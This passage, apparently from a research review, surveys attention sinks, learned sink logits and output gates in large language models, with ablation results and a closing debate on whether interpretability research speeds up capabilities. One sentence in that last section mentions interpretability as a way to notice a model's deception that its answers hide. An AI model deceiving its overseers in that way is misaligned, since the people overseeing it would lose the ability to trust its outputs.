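| Ordinary full attention | 131,072 | 85.6% | 1,048,576 | 97.9% |

In the layers with an indexer, one learned number can keep a head's output near zero at any text length. In the heavily compressed layers, that number loses some of its effect in very long texts, but far less than with full attention.

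### Gates in Kimi, Trinity and Muse Glimmer

Kimi K3 is by far the largest model with a confirmed gate. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 190 times as many as the largest model in which Qiu and colleagues tested gates. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists 69 layers of linear attention, called Kimi Delta Attention, and 24 layers of gated multi-head latent attention. Multi-head latent attention is softmax attention that saves memory by storing a short compressed vector instead of full keys and values. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, lists a setting in K3's configuration file that turns on the output gate in the latent attention layers. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, also describe the gate as part of K3's softmax layers.

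The linear layers have a gate too, but it can't be there to remove a softmax sink. *Super Apriel* (2026) gives the rule by which such a layer updates its state S, a table of numbers that stands in for the cache:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

For each new token, the layer fades the table's old contents by the factors α, removes part of what it had stored under the key k, and writes the value v there with strength β. A query then reads from the table. This read uses no softmax, so the weights don't have to add up to one, and a query that matches nothing in the table returns almost nothing. The layer then applies its own output gate to the result.

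Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter predecessor of K3, is hard to classify. Its linear layers have output gates, but its softmax layers may not. In a short overview, Raschka says the only new component in K3 is in the feed-forward part of the model. If that is literally true, Kimi Linear already had the softmax gate, but the overview could easily have left out such a small part.

Two of the models with gates contain no linear attention. Raschka found that all 60 layers of Trinity Large have a gate with a separate factor for each entry of the output, and that 45 of those layers have a window of 4,096 tokens. Muse Glimmer repeats a four-layer block 13 times, according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer*. In each block, three layers have a 2,048-token window and one has full attention. Both kinds of layer have gates.

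The descriptions of these models rarely give a reason for the gate. Qiu and colleagues found that the gate helped most after YaRN had changed a model's position encoding. That benefit doesn't apply to Kimi K3, which has no position encoding, or to the full-attention layers of Trinity Large and Muse Glimmer, which have none either. Steadier training is a more likely motive for a model as expensive as K3, but this is a guess.

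### Short windows and linear layers

All three developers with a confirmed sink logit combine it with short attention windows. In gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash, some layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 adds a window of recent tokens to its compressed attention. A fixed logit suits a short window, but Xiaomi took its design from gpt-oss, so the three choices aren't independent.

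Tencent's Hy4 family may be an exception. The serving program vLLM has code for sinks in these models, but Raschka's gallery lists a sliding window only for the smallest of the three, Hy4-flash. If the two larger models also have a sink logit, they combine it with sparse attention and no sliding window.

Gates are less closely tied to one design than sinks are. The Qwen models and Kimi K3 use them in hybrids of linear and softmax attention, while Trinity Large and Muse Glimmer use them without linear attention, with windows 16 to 32 times as long as the one in gpt-oss.

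Raschka describes the gated softmax layer in the Qwen hybrids as a block tuned to work alongside the linear layers, which compress the text and so lose detail that direct attention can recover. Each softmax layer in a hybrid has to recover detail for several linear layers, and a gate lets its heads output almost nothing, however long the context is. Habit may matter just as much, since a team whose linear layers already end in an output gate risks little by trying one on the softmax layers too.

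The gate is also easier to reuse in other model designs because it works with existing fast attention code, so it avoids the software problems that the sink logit caused after gpt-oss was released.

### Whether anyone dropped a device

No developer is known to have removed a sink logit or a gate from a later version of a model. The clearest test is Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, a little over three months after K3. Moonshot replaced the attention in all 24 softmax layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which an indexer selects up to 2,048 tokens for each query, but kept the gate in each of those layers. Alibaba also kept its gate from Qwen3-Next through Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6.

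DeepSeek probably kept V4's sink logit in V4.1-Flash, but this is unconfirmed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) sets out to simplify V4's compressed attention while largely preserving its attention to nearby tokens, with a window of 128. It names the parts that DeepSeek removed, including the overlap between neighbouring compressed entries and a position encoding inside the compressor. The sink logit is not among them, but that is weaker evidence than a formula or a line of code would be. The updated weights of 17 October don't settle the question, since vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports that the architecture stayed the same.

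Developers keep using sinks and gates, but this is only weak evidence that the mechanisms help. Proving that either has become unnecessary would take a large training run without it, and few teams would pay for one to remove something that adds so little overhead.

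## Does removing the sink cause the gains?

Gated models predict text better than ordinary ones and have much weaker sinks, but the weaker sinks may be a side effect of whatever causes the improvement. If removing the sink is the cause, other methods that remove it should bring similar gains, and changes that leave it in place should bring little. The Qwen ablations give one reason to doubt this, since a gate on the values improved perplexity while the first token kept most of its attention. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 test both predictions more directly.

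### Softmax-off-by-one at 1.4 billion parameters

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2-style models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with Miller's softmax-off-by-one. They report how often, over all heads and positions, the first token received more attention than any other token. In the largest model, this fell from 65% to 3.3%. These figures aren't shares of attention, despite the paper's wording. The first token's share fell from 46% to 4% in a separate test with 130 million parameters.

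The 1.4-billion-parameter result also combines two changes. Kaul and colleagues replaced Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, with their own variant, OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages. This stops a few dimensions from repeatedly receiving outsized updates. They report results for each change separately at 130 million parameters. The table shows the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

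| Change | Perplexity | First token ranks first | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-off-by-one | 22.7 | 2.4% | 1,134 | 967 |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 |
| Both | 22.8 | 1.9% | 318 | 262 |

Softmax-off-by-one nearly eliminates the first token's dominance, but perplexity improves by only 0.2. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, both changes together lower perplexity from 13.4 to 13.3. If the sink were limiting these models' performance, removing it should have improved perplexity more.

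The large activations at other tokens hardly change with softmax-off-by-one, so they must have a partly separate cause. This makes the paper's most striking result harder to interpret. Simple 4-bit quantization of the weights raised the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578, but the modified model's only to 13.6. The modified model used both softmax-off-by-one and OrthoAdam, so OrthoAdam may account for much of the improvement.

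### Softpick and sigmoid attention

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, went further and let weights reach exactly zero:

softpick(x)ᵢ = max(e^(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / (|e^(x₁) − 1| + … + |e^(xₙ) − 1|)

A token with a negative logit gets no weight but still adds to the denominator. The weights can therefore add up to less than one, and training can still adjust the logits of tokens with zero weight. Zuhri and colleagues trained models of two sizes, on 52 billion and 104 billion tokens. The table counts heads with a sink using Gu and colleagues' 30% threshold.

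| Measure | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 36.25% | 36.21% | 49.43% | 43.51% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy (science questions) | 60.35% | 61.11% | 72.73% | 68.60% |

At 340 million parameters, replacing softmax with Softpick eliminated every sink but made almost no difference to performance. At 1.8 billion, it also eliminated the sinks, but the model was clearly worse on every benchmark and its training loss was 0.12 higher. Both Softpick models used the softmax baseline's settings, so tuning might narrow the gap. Still, neither model gained much from having no sinks.

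Zuhri and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failure at the larger size. The first is that some heads become almost permanently inactive. At the end of training, 20.9% of heads in the larger model had an output near zero on at least 95% of tokens, compared with 9.1% in the smaller one. The second is that irrelevant tokens dilute a good match. Softpick gives these tokens no weight, but they still add to its denominator, which shrinks the useful part of the output. Suppose one token has logit 5 and 1,000 others have logit −3. Softmax gives the match a weight of about 0.75, while Softpick gives it 0.13, because each irrelevant token adds 0.95 to Softpick's denominator. With 10,000 such tokens, the weights fall to 0.23 and 0.015.

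They also compared several methods in short training runs of 340-million-parameter models. The share of heads with a sink was 34.9% with softmax, 16.4% with softmax-off-by-one, 8.8% with a learned sink logit and 2.0% with a gate. Softmax-off-by-one was much less effective here than in Kaul and colleagues' models, so its effect evidently depends on the rest of the design. The runs were too short to give useful benchmark scores.

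Sigmoid attention gives up normalization altogether. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, from Apple, compute each weight from its own logit:

aⱼ = σ(xⱼ + b), with b = −ln n for a text of n tokens

Without b, a logit of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, so the weights of 4,096 tokens would add up to 2,048 at the start of training. Setting b to −ln 4,096 reduces the total to about 1. Ramapuram and colleagues identify these large initial outputs as the main reason earlier attempts at sigmoid attention failed. They also controlled the outputs with ALiBi position encoding or an extra normalization step.

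With these corrections, sigmoid attention matched softmax's prediction quality on language, images and speech, including in billion-parameter language models. The sigmoid attention kernel ran about 17% faster than FlashAttention-2 on an Nvidia H100, which sped up inference overall by about 8%. Prediction quality didn't improve in Gu and colleagues' billion-parameter comparison either, where sigmoid attention removed nearly all the sinks but had a slightly higher loss than softmax.

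### Gains without removing the sink

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, separates two things that a gate might do. It can let a head contribute nothing (abstention), or it can suppress values that carry irrelevant material (noise filtering). For abstention, Wang used a learned sink logit. For filtering, he used a gate that depends only on the value it multiplies:

vⱼ → σ(w · vⱼ + c) × vⱼ

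where w and c are learned for each head. This value gate leaves the sink in place. Wang trained each version three times, with the same data order for all versions. The table gives the average reduction in loss compared with ordinary attention.

| Addition | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit | 0.0185 | 0.0068 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 |
| Value gate | 0.0113 | 0.0094 | 0.0091 | – |
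| Both | 0.0221 | 0.0133 | 0.0106 | 0.0193 |

At 50 and 124 million parameters, the value gate helps more than the sink logit does, so a model can get much of the benefit of gating while keeping its sink. The separation isn't perfect, because a value gate that suppresses everything a head attends to also shrinks the head's output. The effects are also tiny, since reducing the loss by 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1%. At 350 million parameters, the sink logit's gain of 0.0103 has a standard error of 0.0084, which is too large to support Wang's claim that filtering and abstention contribute equally at that size.

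*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* approaches the question through head collapse, in which a fixed minority of heads does most of the work. It measures a head's activity as the share of attention that doesn't go to the sink, or as the gate's factor in a gated model. A balancing loss then penalizes uneven activity:

extra loss = λ × Σ over layers of H × (standard deviation / mean)²

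H is the number of heads in a layer, the standard deviation and mean are taken over the heads' average activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A layer whose heads all give 90% of their attention to the first token incurs no penalty, so the loss discourages unequal use of the sink but not the sink itself. The table gives average scores over ten benchmarks for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

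| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Sink logit | Gate | Ordinary attention with balancing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 | 40.82 |
| 1B | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 | 43.35 |
| 2B | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 | 46.83 |

At all three model sizes, ordinary attention with the balancing loss scores higher than either device without it, so replacing the first-token sink is not necessary for gains of this size. Replacing it also does not prevent head collapse, which appears even earlier in training in the gated models. The balancing loss helps those models too, and at two billion parameters the gated model with this loss has the highest average, 47.70. But the paper gives only one score per model, and many of these differences are below one point.

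The paper also notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4 despite the learned sink logit, similar to what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b. If a model still has a sink, its benchmark scores can't measure the benefit of removing it.

### When the sink shrinks and predictions get worse

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, compare the learned sink logit and the gate with a device of their own, which rescales the softmax weights and adds a constant:

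aⱼ = α × softmax(x)ⱼ + (ᾱ − α)/N

The model computes α from the current token, ᾱ is a running average of α, and N is the number of keys. The student models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, were trained to imitate larger models using 20 billion tokens. These are the results at 3 billion parameters. Perplexity is measured on C4, a collection of web text, and accuracy is averaged over six reasoning benchmarks.

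| Attention | Added parameters, in millions | Training loss | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 2.65 | 44.9 | 60.8% |
| Sink logit | under 0.1 | 2.65 | 48.5 | 61.6% |
| Gate | 264.2 | 2.65 | 44.6 | 61.6% |
| Affine-scaled | 2.1 | 2.64 | 40.8 | 62.4% |
| Affine-scaled and gate | 266.3 | 2.63 | 42.7 | 63.1% |

The sink logit reduced attention to the first token, but C4 perplexity was worse than with ordinary attention at all three sizes, so a weaker sink doesn't guarantee better predictions. The gate's results are harder to interpret because it added 264 million parameters, and training a model to imitate a larger one may favour different mechanisms than ordinary training does.

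Affine scaling reduced first-token attention further and gave better results, but the gains could come from mixing selective attention with a plain average of all the values. If a query has N tokens in view, this mixing doesn't change the total weight, because the weights add up to α + (ᾱ − α) = ᾱ for any α. Bae and colleagues measured widely varying totals, which the formula allows when the causal mask hides some of the N tokens, but the mixing could explain the gains in either case.

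### Outliers that do useful work

In a later paper from the Qwen team, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that outliers serve to rescale other values. A large sink logit shrinks the softmax weights on all other tokens, and a large entry in a vector shrinks all its other entries in the normalization before each layer. They call the second kind of outlier a residual sink. Unlike massive activations, it occurs in the same dimension at nearly every token.

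For example, if a vector has 2,048 entries, one of which is 100 while the rest have size 1, normalization divides them all by about 2.4. The ordinary entries shrink to 0.41. The large entry becomes 41, but a learned scale factor can then shrink it further. In one model, that factor was as low as 0.004, which would reduce 41 to 0.16. The outlier shrinks the other entries but contributes little itself, like a sink token with a small value vector.

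Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens to test whether models need these outliers. Clipping caps activations in the residual stream at a fixed size. GatedNorm adds a small gate after each normalization step.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipping at 100 | – | diverged |
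| Attention gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Attention gate, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Attention gate and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping the largest activations makes the model worse or stops it from training at all, so removing them is not enough by itself to improve predictions. With the gate in place, the model loses only 0.003 when activations are clipped at 10, presumably because the gate gives it another way to control the size of its attention output.

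Another comparison suggests that reducing outliers does not by itself improve predictions. A version of GatedNorm with one factor for the whole vector reduced residual sinks about as much as the version with a factor for each entry. But its loss stayed close to the baseline, while the version with a factor for each entry lowered the loss. This supports the view that gates help by giving the model finer control. The paper's headline gain of 2 points comes from adding GatedNorm to models that already had gated attention, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing attention sinks.

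### Harmful, or a solution that costs too much

The case against sinks is strongest for low-precision arithmetic. In Kaul and colleagues' test, basic 4-bit quantization of the weights raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.7 to over 190,000, though more elaborate methods avoid such failures. However, developers may be able to suppress the outliers without removing the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the normalization can suppress massive activations while sinks remain, and that either can be suppressed without making language modelling worse.

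The argument that sinks waste attention is weaker, because a head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink does the same amount of computation as any other. A more plausible drawback is that queries must stay close to the first token's key, which could leave less room to distinguish other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows such clustering in two-dimensional plots of queries and keys, but doesn't test whether it makes predictions worse.

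Idle heads are inefficient, but the sink may only be how they stay idle. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that sink heads cluster in redundant parts of a model. Yet removing the start token from a trained model can badly damage it, so some heads may be expendable even though the model needs the sink token. Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require a sink under softmax, and the over-mixing account also gives the sink a useful role.

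The evidence suggests that the sink is more likely a working solution with a harmful side effect than a defect. A replacement has to do the same job without producing outliers, and moving the outliers elsewhere in the model isn't enough. Qiu and colleagues tried adding a learned scale before normalization, which roughly halved the largest activation in a model with 24.6 billion parameters. After 4-bit quantization, that model's average score fell by 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the model with only the attention gate and 1.2 for the model with both the gate and GatedNorm.

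### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would vary the sink and the gate independently, using four models:

- ordinary attention, with its usual sink
- ordinary attention with a learned key whose value is zero, which takes over from the first token
- gated attention
- gated attention with a training penalty that keeps first-token attention at the level of the ordinary model

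If the first-token sink causes the difference, the second model should do as well as the third, and the fourth should lose most of the gate's advantage. Gu and colleagues trained only a very small model of the second kind, and its loss hardly changed. None of these studies trained the fourth.

All four models would need the same data in the same order and the same number of parameters, with several runs each, since many of the differences are around 0.01. The researchers should compare them at a shared learning rate and again at each model's best rate. Wang's versions share their training settings, so his comparison can't detect a benefit from training at a higher rate, which was one of the gate's clearest advantages in the Qwen ablations. Given Softpick's results, the researchers should also include models with at least a few billion parameters. They should measure loss, quantized performance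 and long-text performance separately, because the sink could matter for one and not the others.

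## How much credit belongs to the interpretability observation

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to explain its behaviour. Many do this for safety, because a developer who understands a model's reasoning might notice deception that its answers don't reveal. Some worry that the same understanding helps developers build more capable models. Attention sinks are a useful test of this worry, because researchers discovered them by looking inside models, and developers have since built sink logits or gates into some of the largest open models.

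### The worry about capabilities

*Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of H3, a language model design from December 2022 that replaces attention with a method that needs less additional computation as the text gets longer. Its designers said they took inspiration from Anthropic's research on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability with such gains before, but that none, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

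That reply is harder to defend for sinks and gates, since DeepSeek-V4 has a sink logit and Kimi K3 has a gate. If these features came from interpretability, at least one of its findings is still used in very large models.

Commenters on another LessWrong post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, argue both sides. One expects that any insight deep enough to help align a network will also help improve it, and doubts that anyone can tell in advance which use will benefit more. Another thinks research will rarely improve training by accident, because improving it is hard and many people are already trying. A third mentions better quantization as one way that understanding leads to more powerful systems. Better quantization was also Bondarenko and colleagues' goal in studying outliers.

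### A test for credit

One way to judge the observation's importance is to ask whether each technique would have appeared within about a year if nobody had inspected attention weights. This measures how much the observation changed events, not its scientific merit. A researcher who makes a discovery a month before someone else still deserves credit, even though the resulting technique would have appeared anyway.

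Nobody can test whether developers would have found the technique without the interpretability observation, so the evidence is indirect. There are three kinds: the reasons developers sometimes give for a design, whether other teams reached the same technique by a different route, and how much trial and error it would have taken to find it.

### Keeping the first tokens

In an August 2025 post for MIT HAN Lab, Xiao recalls that after the sliding window failed, he plotted the attention patterns in models such as Llama 2 and saw that most layers directed a lot of attention to the first tokens. This led him to the fix, which was to stop deleting those tokens. He called them attention sinks because they reminded him of sink nodes in graph theory, which have incoming connections but no outgoing ones.

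Xiao wrote this two years later, and people tend to remember their research as tidier than it was. Still, the order is plausible, because anyone who tested a sliding window on a long text would have seen the collapse first.

Researchers examined the attention maps before arriving at the fix, but they might have found it without them. When the collapse began, only the loss of the oldest tokens had changed the model's input, so an obvious next experiment was to put them back. Even a crude attempt would have worked, since a single initial token repairs most of the damage. An engineer might also have kept the first tokens because a chatbot's instructions are usually at the start of the text.

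An engineer working by trial and error would also have had to keep the distance to the first tokens within the range used in training. If the engineer had left the first tokens of Llama 2 at their original positions, the model would probably have worked for about 4,000 tokens and then failed again. But Llama 2 was trained on texts of that length, so the second failure would also have been a strong clue.

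Two other methods show that researchers could find nearly the same fix without seeing a sink in an attention map. Han and colleagues developed theirs by studying attention logits and the output of Llama's first layer, and H2O tends to keep the sink even if its user doesn't know that sinks exist. These methods are good evidence that the fix didn't depend on Xiao's plots. Because both used information from inside the model, they are weaker evidence that researchers would have found the fix without looking inside at all.

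The fix would probably have appeared within months without the attention maps, but the explanation would have been harder to find without them. Xiao says he and his colleagues trained models with a dedicated sink token because they wondered why Llama 2 needed four initial tokens instead of one. Someone who had found the fix by changing the cache would have had less reason to try that experiment, which requires training a model from scratch.

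### The sink logit

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the learned bias in the softmax as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks". It cites two sources there, presumably Miller's blog post and the StreamingLLM paper. In his post for MIT HAN Lab, Xiao makes the stronger claim that the card "explicitly attributes" the design to StreamingLLM.

The card calls OpenAI's bias "similar to" two earlier ideas, one of which is Miller's, but doesn't explain how OpenAI arrived at the design. That wording doesn't rule out influence. OpenAI also uses it to compare the placement of its normalization layers to GPT-2, and says elsewhere that the new models build on GPT-2. The dates allow for influence too. The models' training data extends to June 2024, so OpenAI probably settled the final design around then or later, when both Miller's post and the StreamingLLM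 paper had been public for months.

Other developers are clearer about their sources:

| Developer | Device | Sources it names | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | sink logit | off-by-one attention and attention sinks | none |
| Xiaomi | sink logit | gpt-oss for the design, four studies of sinks for the theory | models trained with and without it |
| DeepSeek | sink logit | OpenAI, Xiao and colleagues | none alongside the formula |
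| Alibaba | gate | LSTMs and other gated networks | over 30 variants |

Xiaomi cites papers by Xiao, Sun, Gu, Qiu and their colleagues only to say that researchers are still working out the theory. It made the sink logit its default after comparing trained models. DeepSeek cites OpenAI and Xiao et al. in *DeepSeek-V4*, where it calls the sink a "trick" and describes it under "Other Details". Neither company claims to have found the technique by inspecting its own models.

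MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reportedly tried a sink logit like the one in gpt-oss after seeing first-token sinks in its own attention maps. It left the logit out because it brought no clear gain. An appendix to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the experiment. If this account is right, the observation prompted the experiment, but MiniMax based its design decision on the result.

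The device could have existed without this research, since Facebook's and Google's software already offered similar options. The code doesn't show whether its developers had looked at attention maps. A developer who wanted short attention windows had a reason to try such an option, since short windows alone made Xiaomi's test model worse.

The test is also cheap for a large developer. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. One of Xiaomi's test models had 32 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens, while MiMo-V2-Flash has 15 billion active parameters and trained on 27 trillion:

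(32 billion × 250 billion) / (15 billion × 27 trillion) ≈ 2%

So one extra training run, at about 2% of the cost of the final model, was enough to show that the sink logit helped.

Even so, the option in old code seems to have attracted little interest until Miller and Xiao et al. explained why a head might need it, and several developers have since adopted the design. Without those explanations, the sink logit might well have taken more than a year longer to reach a major release, so the observation probably contributed more to it than to the other two techniques. This is a guess about OpenAI's reasons, which OpenAI hasn't published.

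### The gate

Qiu and colleagues set out to study gates rather than attention sinks. They trace gating from LSTMs, a type of network introduced in 1997 that uses gates to control which information it keeps, through later designs to linear attention. They complained that developers kept adding gates without measuring their effects.

They give an example from Switch Heads, a design in which a sigmoid gate selects which of several "experts" an attention head uses. When they reduced the number of experts to one, the gate had nothing left to select, yet much of the improvement remained, which suggested that the gate was useful in itself. This finding came from ordinary ablation (removing part of a model and measuring the effect) and required no inspection of attention weights.

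Qiu and colleagues turned to the sink later in their research. They noticed that the best gates were mostly closed, hypothesized that such gates filter out irrelevant text and so weaken the sink, and measured attention to the first token to check. The award committee of NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference, described the paper in the same order. It called the improvement in performance the main finding and listed the weaker sink among the paper's analyses.

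Bondarenko and colleagues' paper also connects inspection to the gate. Qiu and colleagues name it as the work closest to their own, but present it as related research on quantization, not as their starting point. They also cite the Forgetting Transformer, another recent design with a gate on the output of softmax attention, as evidence that gates improve performance.

Alibaba would therefore almost certainly have tested the gate at about the same time without knowing about sinks. Knowing about them did affect which further experiments it ran. Qiu and colleagues say they tested the gated model on long texts because it had no attention sink. The observation may also have helped persuade other developers to adopt the gate.

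### Whether attention maps count

These judgments also depend on what counts as interpretability. An attention map shows how a head distributes its attention, but not what computation the head performs or why. Some researchers reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations of the computation itself, and Xiao's plots would not meet that standard.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes a broader view and argues that long study of attention, including sinks and outlier values, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He counts this study as interpretability, although much of it was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organized, and published it three days after the release of gpt-oss.

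A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* also supports the broad view, defining interpretability as any use of information other than a model's inputs and outputs to predict or describe its behaviour. Attention maps meet this definition, but a graph of perplexity does not. By that standard, Xiao's first clue came from ordinary testing and his explanation from interpretability.

The broad definition seems more useful for the debate about capabilities, because a plot made in an afternoon can affect a model's design as much as a careful proof. But under this definition, the claim that interpretability improves models is less surprising, since engineers have always looked inside systems that fail and few people would want them to stop.

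Under the narrow definition, there is little sign that interpretability influenced any release. The detailed explanations of how sinks form in Llama and GPT-2 appeared in 2026, after gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next were released. Two earlier studies, one by Sun and colleagues and one by Gu and colleagues, could have had an effect. Qiu and colleagues say Sun's work on massive activations inspired one of their measurements, but they took that measurement after building the gate. Xiaomi cites both studies, but only when discussing the theory, which is unsettled.

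The released designs don't closely follow the mechanistic results either. OpenAI used one fixed number per head instead of the zero-value key that had fully replaced the first-token sink in Gu and colleagues' experiments. But papers can influence developers who never cite them, so this evidence can't rule out an effect on the designs.

### Large credit or small

Potts doesn't say which improvements came from the study of sinks, but there is still a good case for giving it large credit. A developer can change a transformer in countless ways, and most changes don't help. If each test costs 2% as much as the final training run, fifty tests cost as much as the run, so developers need a reason to try one idea before another. Inspection provided that reason for Vig's null position and for Bondarenko and colleagues' gate. Miller relied on Bondarenko and colleagues' analysis, and OpenAI then compared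 its bias to his proposal. MIT HAN Lab reports that, in the same summer as Xiao's discovery, other researchers at Meta found that vision transformers put heavy attention on uninformative background patches. Potts credits that work with improving vision models through extra "register" tokens.

This argument is strongest for the sink logit, where one idea can be traced from paper to paper. It is weaker for the gate, because neural networks had used gates for decades and Qiu and colleagues had a reason unrelated to sinks to test one. According to NeurIPS, their search was also possible only with industrial-scale computing resources. Alibaba could find the answer by training models, while a smaller team would have had to reason towards it.

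The argument for giving the observation little credit rests on the delay between noticing sinks and using them. Clark and colleagues suggested the no-op explanation in 2019, but for four years nobody is known to have turned it into a widely adopted technique. Progress came once engineers had practical problems with long conversations and low-precision arithmetic. Developers who published evidence for the techniques that followed justified them with benchmark scores.

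The delay shows that the observation was not enough by itself, but it may still have been necessary. In 2019, models were small and few people ran them on endless text, so few people needed the fix. Benchmark scores also show only whether an idea works, and someone has to think of the idea first. The argument for giving the observation little credit is still stronger for kept sink tokens and gates, since each could likely have been found another way. For the sink logit, there is too little evidence to strongly favour either side.

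The people who turned sinks into techniques worked on efficient inference and quantization, and they did their own inspection of the models because something had gone wrong. This may be the most relevant fact for safety researchers deciding whether to publish, since secrecy on their part would probably have delayed that work very little. The history also fits the view, in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, that research rarely improves models unless someone is trying to improve them. It is less reassuring about findings that already point to a specific change, such as Vig's null position, which any developer with a reason to try it could have tried.
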